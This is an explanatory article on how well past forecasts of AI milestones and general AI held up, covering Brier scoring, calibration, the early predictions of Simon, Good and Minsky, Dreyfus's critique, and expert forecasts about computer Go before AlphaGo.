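# Errors in predicting AI milestones and what they imply for timelines to general AI

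## What counts as an error in predicting an AI milestone?

People have forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s. Many of these forecasts concern milestones. A milestone is a stated task or score that an AI system either has or has not reached by a given date, such as beating the world chess champion or scoring 90% on a particular exam. Other forecasts concern general AI (often called AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. These are hard to check, so people often use the record of milestone forecasts to judge how far to trust them.

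That record has errors in both directions. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took until 1997 for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the champion, Garry Kasparov. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) had given a probability of 2.3% in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

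Simon's prediction was off by thirty years. The superforecasters' error is harder to state, because they gave the event about a 1 in 43 chance and didn't rule it out.

### Dates, scores and general AI

Some forecasts give a date for a task, so their error is naturally measured in years. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would take for various tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school essay, to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) later checked the answers for 32 of these tasks.

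Other forecasts fix the date and leave the score open. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports a survey that asked people to predict the best score any AI would reach by 31 December 2025 on RE-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for scoring AI systems) made up of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. Errors in these forecasts are measured in points. Converting points into years requires knowing how fast scores were rising at the time, so a ten-point miss might equal weeks of progress on one benchmark and years on another.

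Forecasts of general AI also give a date, but the target has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from the same 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two targets sound nearly the same, but the answers are 69 years apart. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues also found no forecast of general AI that had come due and could be scored, so even the best-informed forecasters have no track record on that question.

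### Median dates and resolution

A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. The spread of probability around that date matters as much as the date itself. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 15 people answered the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The forecasters' combined prediction gave a 25% chance of this happening before 21 June 2025, a 50% chance before 21 November 2025 and a 75% chance before 25 August 2026, with a 7.1% chance of it happening in 2030 or later. So half of the probability lies between June 2025 and August 2026. A gold in March 2026 would have come four months after the median but still well within the range these people expected.

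Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* says that a forecaster's 50% confidence dates should be too early about as often as they are too late. A single milestone arriving after its median date therefore doesn't count against the forecast, but a long run of late arrivals does.

The median also depends on how the question is worded. AI Impacts (2017) found modest evidence that people give later forecasts when asked how probable an event is by a certain year than when asked in which year it will reach a certain probability. In the 2016 survey, respondents asked for a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 40 years away, but the median answer from those asked for the chance within 40 years was 30%. The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. Levermore compared the two wordings on ten of them and found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, the same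 for three and earlier ones for two. An error measured against an exact year therefore partly reflects the wording of the question.

Somebody must then judge whether the event has happened, under rules stated in advance. Forecasters call this judgement resolution, and it can change the size of an error considerably. For OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer-use tasks, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a median forecast of 60% with a best result of 72.6%. Epoch AI had first recorded the result as 66.3%, so the later figure doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Costa (2026) explains in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that scores can shift like this because they depend not only on the model but also on the version of the benchmark, the prompts and software around the model, the computing budget during the test and the grading method.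 If a resolution rule doesn't specify these, people can dispute whose forecast was right.

### The Brier score

For forecasts that come as probabilities, the usual measure of error is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f_N − o_N)²]

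Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take three invented forecasts, all for the end of the same year:

| Invented forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI passes a certain bar exam | 0.9 | 1 (happened) | 0.01 |
| An AI wins a certain video-game tournament | 0.7 | 0 (did not) | 0.49 |
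| A robot folds a basket of laundry in five minutes | 0.2 | 0 (did not) | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, so their average over the three rows is 0.18. If the forecaster had given the video-game win a probability of 1, the squared gap in the middle row would have been 1.00 and the average would have been 0.35.

Levermore notes that perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33. So 0.18 is respectable and 0.35 is worse than random, although the two forecasters differ in only one answer. With only three questions, a single answer can change the score this much.

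Because the gap is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. If the true chance of an event is p and she states q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when q equals p. The second term is due to luck, and skill can't reduce it. It is largest for events near 50% and almost zero for events that are nearly certain either way, so a low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy.

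The score also barely distinguishes between very confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Someone who gave 2% to an event that then happened scores 0.96, and someone who gave 0.1% scores 0.998, though the second forecaster gave the event one-twentieth the probability. In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute adopted the Brier Index for ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the index restates the same score on a scale where 50% equals coin-flip guessing and 100% equals perfect foresight, without changing how forecasters rank.

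### Calibration, and what one miss is worth

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she assigns a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. A single forecast cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated, because calibration is a property of a set of forecasts.

This is why a single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated events. About two should happen, and the chance that none does is only 12%. A critic looking for an event that happened after the forecaster called it unlikely would therefore find at least one 88% of the time.

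A single miss carries some information. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists in AI gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' figure. A reader who had trusted both groups equally should now favor the specialists by that factor on that question.

Checking calibration properly takes many forecasts at each level of probability, and there are few AI milestones. When Levermore tried it on the 2016 survey, he had seven tasks in the group around 50% and only one above 90%. AI milestones are also related to each other, a problem weather forecasters mostly don't have. One unexpected advance in language models can bring ten milestones forward together, and ten misses with a common cause are closer to one large miss than to ten small ones.

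### Early, late and not yet known

Most of the milestones that people have forecast are still open, which distorts any count of early and late arrivals. Until its forecast date passes, a milestone can count as early if AI has reached it, but it cannot count as late.

Suppose a panel in 2020 forecasts dates for eight tasks, and suppose the panel is exactly as likely to err one way as the other:

| Invented tasks | Forecast date | Actual arrival | Verdict at the end of 2026 | Verdict at the end of 2035 |
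|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2024 | 2022 | early | early |
| C, D | 2024 | 2026 | late | late |
| E, F | 2030 | 2025 | early | early |
| G, H | 2030 | 2035 | still open | late |

Someone checking the panel's predictions at the end of 2026 counts four milestones that arrived early and two that arrived late, and concludes that the panel was too cautious about AI. By the end of 2035, the count is four early and four late.

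Real counts have the same problem. Asterisk compared the dates from the 2016 survey with what had happened since, found six misses in each direction and concluded that the experts leaned neither toward optimism nor toward pessimism. In its table, the researchers' median date was 2026 both for an AI that could explain its choice of moves in a computer game and for one that could work out the physical laws of a virtual world. Asterisk judged that AI had managed the first in 2022, so it counted as an early arrival. AI had not managed the second, but that task was left out of the count because 2026 had not yet come. Such a tally is biased toward early arrivals, so the full set may well include more late ones than the even split suggests.

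One remedy is to count only the tasks whose forecast dates have passed, since a task cannot be late before then. This leaves a smaller sample, limited to the tasks the experts expected soonest. Levermore instead took the probability the experts had given each task of happening by the date he checked, and scored it against whether the task had happened. A task expected for 2046 and still undone in 2023 then rightly counts in the experts' favour.

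Errors in timing are also asymmetric. A task forecast for seven years ahead can arrive at most seven years early, but it can be late by any amount. If a task is late and still undone, its delay so far is only a minimum, so averages that include it understate the true delay.

### Feasible, demonstrated and in use

Anyone checking a forecast also has to decide which event marks the milestone. The 2016 survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't observe this, so Levermore instead checked whether any AI had done the task and its makers had said so publicly. To allow for the year of work in the definition, he looked only at forecasts for the first five and a half of the six and a half years since the survey. His test can miss feasible tasks that no laboratory has done or announced, so, as he says,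 his count is probably too low, which makes AI progress look slower relative to the forecasts than it was. He was also unsure of his judgements under this test, and put the number of tasks achieved at ten, with a 90% confidence interval from seven to fifteen.

Ordinary use comes later still. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it appears in products, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages vary widely. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

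The same forecast can therefore be both too early and too late. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will draft routine legal contracts by 2025. If a laboratory could have built the system in 2023 but demonstrated it in 2025, and law firms adopted it in 2028, then the forecast was two years too late, exactly right or three years too early, depending on what the forecaster meant by "will draft". The title of the Metaculus question about Olympiad gold is ambiguous in the same way. Only a publicly available model counts, so a medal-level result from a model that stays inside its laboratory would leave the question open.

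### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

Forecasts from past decades are hard to score, even with these tools. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) tried to score forecasts of all kinds that looked ten or more years ahead. He produced little more than a list of reasons why this is difficult.

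The first problem is vague wording, which can make it unclear whether a forecast came true. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is either right or wrong. A 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that beat people at chess, a classic high-IQ task, would qualify. If so, the forecast came true three years early. If the phrase meant a machine of broad intelligence, the forecast failed badly. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That might describe several different decades of the internet's growth, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

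Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans who would be aged 14 and over in 2000. Muehlhauser commissioned researchers to check it, and they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

Old forecasts also rarely come with a probability. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. Brier's formula can't be used without the forecast probability f, and words like "likely" can't replace it because people use them for very different probabilities.

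A forecaster can score well by predicting only what is obvious, so a score is informative only when compared with the score of a simple baseline on the same questions, such as a straight line through past data or a poll of educated people. If one of ten unlikely events happens, someone who gave all ten a probability of zero gets a Brier score of 0.10, better than the 0.18 in the invented example above, without any knowledge of the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had come due, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either a rule that nothing would change or a rule that the current trend would continue. Many of those questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well.

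Muehlhauser adds that most past forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy, because nobody planned to check their forecasts. The studies that avoid most of these faults, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, mainly cover shorter-range forecasts. Most questions in his Good Judgment Project were about events one to six months away, and the "long-term" results in his 2005 book on expert political judgement were mostly for forecasts three to five years out. Forecasts of general AI usually cover much longer periods.

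## How wrong were the early predictions about chess and human-level machines?

Simon made his chess prediction on 14 November 1957, in a talk at the banquet of an operations-research conference in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with his colleague Allen Newell, and it came out in print the following year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon expected four things within ten years:

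- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

He added that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does, but he gave no date.

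### Forty years instead of ten

Deep Blue's win in 1997 came about 40 years after Simon's talk, four times the ten years he gave as a maximum. This slightly understates his error, since he presumably thought it could happen sooner.

The other three predictions are harder to date because they depend on words like "important" and "considerable". By the early 1960s, for example, a program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. The British mathematician I. J. Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), gave this as an example of a proof better than the programmers would have thought of themselves. But the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), pointed out that the theorem is the first one students of geometry prove, and that the "new" proof goes back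 to Pappus, around AD 300.

Simon had little evidence for his prediction about chess. A program at Los Alamos had played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board and had beaten a beginner. Another, on an IBM 704, had played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. In 1958 Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw described their own chess program and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers the power they needed. Dreyfus reports that their program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

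People at the time disagreed about the ten-year prediction. A Russian computer scientist called it "conservative", while a chess expert quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembers laughing at it "because I knew too much about chess".

### Dates for human-level machines

Some early researchers believed that anyone who built a machine that mastered chess would have found the core of human intelligence, which helps explain why they were also optimistic about machines that could match people at everything. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past AI forecasts and traced many of these predictions to their original sources.

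Good's predictions are the most useful because he kept giving dates. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave a single year, 1978. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the intelligence of a baby to cost many times more than that, but one with the intelligence of a baby Isaac Newton to cost only slightly more than the ordinary baby. People could then educate this machine and ask it to design a better one. He put the cost at between $50 million and $5 billion, based on the number of neurons in the human cortex.

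Good wrote that his expectations might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines that retrieved information, translated languages and wrote uninspired poetry. But he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such limit.

In 1965 Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected it within a few decades. Muehlhauser found that Good's estimate by then was "c. 1994 ± 10".

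| Forecast | Central date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | 1979 | 20 |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| Good, 1970 | 1994 | 24 |

Between 1962 and 1970, his predicted date moved sixteen years later. His last range ended in 2004, and no such machine existed by then.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this almost impossible to refute, though he died in 2016 without seeing it happen. He was firmer in 1967, when he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline was between 1992 and 1997. Deep Blue, which arrived at the end of that period, could only play chess.

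### Quotations that make the record look worse

The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* that Minsky had told him a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in "from three to eight years". Two histories of AI report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up".

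There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach's article misspelled the name of its subject, the robot Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach, said Darrach described demonstrations that never took place.

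Minsky's account of what he believed in 1970 is less well supported. He later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, and the earliest record he could find of Minsky saying this is from 1981, after the early optimism had failed. The 1967 statement is a better guide to Minsky's views because he published it himself.

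People usually quote Simon's best-known sentence about general AI without its context. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the surrounding passage, he predicted that people in 1980 would still have the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and services that need face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant anything like high-level machine intelligence.

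Simon said that machines would be technically capable of any human work by 1980, and they weren't. The context of his prediction is only a partial defense. It shows that he didn't expect machines to replace every worker, because people can keep jobs even where machines are better, if the machines are more useful elsewhere.

### What other researchers expected

Simon, Good and Minsky are famous partly because they were so optimistic. Most early AI publications give no date for human-level machines, and Muehlhauser suspects the sceptics had less reason to write their views down.

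Some early researchers were more cautious about human-level machines. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers were poor at recognising patterns and at judgement, and that these might need a different kind of computer. Two years later he wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, argued about the subject with Minsky and McCarthy at a panel discussion in 1961. When Minsky bet that a computer would one day read handwriting faster than a human, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Neither Minsky nor McCarthy changed his mind.

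The first survey of experts dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers with the intelligence of a human adult:

| Expected arrival | Years covered | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | by 1992 | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | after 2022 | 42% |

The 27% who were as optimistic as Minsky were wrong. The 32% were also wrong, though some of them by only a few years if general AI arrives soon. The period predicted by the largest group began only recently. (The published shares add up to 101%.) Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Their answers show that Minsky's timeline was a minority view among his colleagues by 1972, although some of them may have become more cautious during the preceding decade. Muehlhauser knew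 of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

### Is human-level AI always "30 years away"?

A common joke is that AI is always twenty or thirty years away. The usual explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound important but is too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested a version of the joke that puts AI 15 to 25 years away.

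They used a database that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had built by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. It held 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. Some predictions were about machines slightly below or far above human level, and he used their dates without adjustment. He also classed each forecaster as an expert (someone who worked in AI, software or a related field) or a non-expert (such as a journalist or novelist).

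Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The rest were scattered so widely that two experts often disagreed by fifty years. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had put AI about as many years away as the others, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions had the same faults.

They also tested a rival theory, the Maes-Garreau law, that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

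The evidence for the 15-to-25-year pattern is weak, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge. About two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the range. Some of the dates also depend on Armstrong's judgment, since he had to decide case by case whether a phrase like "within thirty years" was a range, which he counted as 15 years, or a deadline, which he counted as 30. More importantly, Armstrong and Sotala pooled predictions from six decades, so their data show that 16 to 25 years was a popular answer overall but not that it stayed popular over time.

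The comparisons between groups are weaker still. With samples of 62 and 33, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance, and a considerable difference between experts and non-experts could go undetected. Since 62 and 33 add up to 95, the 15 failed predictions must already be among them, so Armstrong and Sotala partly compared those predictions with themselves. Two groups can also name similar dates for different reasons. Armstrong and Sotala accept that the experts might still turn out to be more accurate.

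Someone who keeps predicting that AI is twenty years away isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose she believes that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. Her median date will always be about twenty years in the future, and if she is right, there is a one in eight chance of waiting more than sixty years. Each of her predictions would then have been reasonable, even though she would look foolish to anyone who collected them.

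Armstrong and Sotala have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on counting dates. People become good at predicting things when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had that feedback. People are also better at predicting how long hard work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. Many forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers were as powerful as the brain, without showing that it needed no new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that any AI timeline should be much more uncertain than its author claims, but not that it should be later.

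### How many waves of optimism were there?

Muehlhauser found only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, in which AI researchers clearly fit their reputation for repeatedly promising human-level machines and failing to deliver them. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was, and they remembered the embarrassment of those failed promises.

The second AI boom, in the 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Investors may well have expected too much from these systems, but they were not buying human-level AI. Leading researchers also warned against the excitement at the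 time. The term "AI winter", meaning a collapse in funding after exaggerated promises, comes from a 1984 panel of AI scientists who wanted to prevent one.

The collected predictions fit this account. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts, in a dataset that also came from MIRI's search, and found only three made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computing power until it matched the brain's and had little to do with expert systems.

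He also found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three narrow groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who knew each other from mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one set of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The interviews appeared on a website MIRI had created, so a search by people from another field might have turned up quite different forecasts.

This weakens the case for a general law about AI predictions. Futurists who spent years discussing the same arguments together would naturally settle on similar dates, so their 18 forecasts provide much less evidence than 18 independent ones. The predictions from the interviews were too recent in 2012 to have failed. The failures people usually cite come from the first group, a handful of scientists in the field's first fifteen years.

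### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Dreyfus was the best-known critic of those scientists while they were still optimistic. Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation, where Dreyfus's brother worked, hired Dreyfus to evaluate the research Newell and Simon were doing there. Newell and Simon vigorously attacked the resulting evaluation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

Dreyfus argued that AI research kept repeating the same pattern. A program would succeed quickly at an easy version of a task, its makers would predict that the full version was close, and then progress would stop. In 1960, the developer of a geometry program said that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they weren't. In machine translation, researchers soon built automatic dictionaries that replaced one word with another. Ten years and about $16 million later, they still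 couldn't get a computer to choose the right meaning of a word from its context.

His explanation was that these programs worked by going through possibilities one at a time, which becomes hopeless when there are too many. People don't seem to do this. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended and only then works out what to do. A reader understands a word from the sentence and the sentence from its words, without first listing every meaning each could have. Nobody knew how to write a program that could pick out what was relevant in this way.

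Much of Dreyfus's 1965 report has held up. A year later, an advisory committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of scientific texts, and the American government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Muehlhauser began his review expecting to find Dreyfus's arguments poor, but finished it thinking they were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

Dreyfus was much less successful with chess. He wrote that no program could play "even amateur chess", and soon afterwards lost to one by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, in a game arranged by Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. But Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, noted that he had also said that digital computers were "near" their limit, and that significant progress on tasks like chess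 would need an entirely different kind of machine. That was a prediction, and it was wrong, because Deep Blue was a digital computer that won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

Papert saw that Dreyfus was wrong to judge all possible digital computers by the tiny ones of the 1950s and early 1960s. Dreyfus never asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. He accepted that a computer could in principle solve chess by search, but treated the practical obstacle as permanent.

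Muehlhauser reads him more generously, as talking only about digital computers programmed with the methods of the time. That makes his claims about language easier to defend, because today's systems learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. His claims about chess still look wrong, because Deep Blue's methods would have been familiar to programmers in the 1960s.

Another complaint about Dreyfus is that anyone who always predicts that AI will fail will be right most of the time. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls him a "baseline predictor" for this reason, but gives him some credit for his explanations. That credit seems fair, because someone who merely expected failure would have had no reason to single out context as the difficulty in translation.

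Dreyfus's most lasting point is that early success does not show that the final goal is within reach. Some researchers defined progress as any movement toward that goal, and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward reaching the moon. A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, uses the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step toward a practical, intelligent machine.

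The fallacy is tempting because people usually solve the easiest parts of a problem first, then expect to solve the rest at the same speed. The linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel saw this in machine translation. Researchers quickly solved many problems and thought they were nearly finished, but the few that remained were much harder.

An early success can still be a real first step. The Los Alamos chess program of 1956 searched through possible moves, and so did Deep Blue. Simon was right that this approach could produce a champion, but he underestimated how much computing power and time it would take. The automatic dictionaries of the 1950s did not lead to good machine translation, which came decades later from systems that learned from large collections of text. In 1957 both fields had promising programs and confident researchers, and it would have been hard to tell from the programs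 alone which field was on the right path.

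## Did computer Go fall earlier than the evidence suggested?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, the best Go programs still lost to good club players. I. J. Good had expected Go to be the harder game. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* quotes him writing in 1965 that Go's principles were "more qualitative and mysterious" than those of chess.

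A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 moves and 80 turns in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²³ in chess. Chess programs handled this by looking some moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had found a formula that judged Go positions well.

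AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, then beat three professionals in under two years. It won 5–0 against the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015; 4–1 against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016; and 3–0 against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. People often cite these wins as proof that AI can arrive long before experts expect.

### The predictions

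Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, made the most pessimistic well-known prediction. In 1997 he told a *New York Times* reporter that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer", as the reporter recalled in an article reprinted in the Deccan Herald. In 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. He answered "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions.

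*AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a March 2016 essay by Brundage, reports two less famous predictions. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. In early 2015, Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

This table shows how many years each predicted date fell after (+) or before (−) the three matches, counting in calendar years:

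| Forecaster | Predicted date | Fan Hui, 2015 | Lee Sedol, 2016 | Ke Jie, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | 2097 or later | +82 | +81 | +80 |
| Yamashita, 2011 | 2015 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Coulom, 2014 | 2024 | +9 | +8 | +7 |
| Bowling, 2015 | 2020 at the latest | correct | correct | correct |

Which column to use depends on what was predicted. Coulom predicted when a program would beat a professional on equal terms, so the Fan Hui match is the right test, and he was about nine years too pessimistic. Yamashita and Bowling predicted when programs would reach superhuman play, for which the Ke Jie match is the better test. By that test, Bowling was right and Yamashita was two years too optimistic.

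Hut's error may be no worse than Coulom's, although it looks far worse. If each man meant his number as a median and assumed the same chance of success every year, Hut gave about a 12% chance to a win by October 2015, and Coulom gave about 10%. Coulom made his prediction only eighteen months before that date. His answer was also much like the one Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, gave in 2007, and Hsu's ten years ended in 2017, the year of the Ke Jie match.

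Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought a win over a professional was "at least a decade away", and the press soon repeated the claim, for example in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. They cite three works to support it, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. By 2012, a decade had passed since each of the first two. The third is the *Wired* article with Coulom's guess, so there is little evidence that experts in 2015 expected a long wait.

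### What Go players could see by 2015

The programs' own results were better evidence. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the gap between the players. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu (a beginner) up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, with each grade worth about one stone. Professionals have their own dan scale, from 1 to 9.

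Go programs improved slowly for decades. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered more than a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. When its sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more. Faster computers hardly helped between about 2000 and 2006 because programs could not make use of the extra speed, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

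That changed in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. From a given position, the program plays thousands of quick, partly random games to the end and counts how many it wins. It then spends more of its time on the moves that have done well. This avoids the need for a formula to judge positions, and the results improve with more computing power. The British Go Association's history gives these wins against professionals:

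| Year | Program | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo, on an 800-node supercomputer | 9 |
| 2010 | MoGo and Many Faces of Go | 7 |
| 2012 | Zen | 4 |
| 2013 | Zen | 3 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | none |

There were other signs of progress. IEEE Spectrum (2014) reported that in 2009 the program Fuego beat a world-class player without a handicap, though on a small board. John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan, won a $1,000 challenge match against a program at the end of 2010, but lost badly to Zen when the challenge was repeated in early 2012.

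From 2008 to 2013 the handicap fell by six stones, to three. A straight line through those two points reaches zero in 2015 or 2016, when AlphaGo won. But a line redrawn in mid-2015, with the record still at three stones, would have reached zero in 2018 or 2019. Both lines rest on a few exhibition games, and the British Go Association is unsure how seriously the professionals took them.

Progress did pause after 2013. In October 2015, the month AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the program Zen lost 3–1 to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur. Even after AlphaGo's success, when Zen beat a professional with a two-stone handicap, Uberdude described the win as a first for a commercial program in the Go forum post *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*

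### Brundage's case that the surprise was overstated

Brundage published his essay just before the Lee match. He thought AlphaGo was an impressive advance, but a less sudden one than people were saying. He knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts when a program would beat a professional, so claims about what "experts" expected rested on a few quotations. Others had been more optimistic. At a gathering about a year earlier, specialists in game AI had generally agreed that a serious effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. The few people who had extrapolated from data, such as Yamashita, were not far off.

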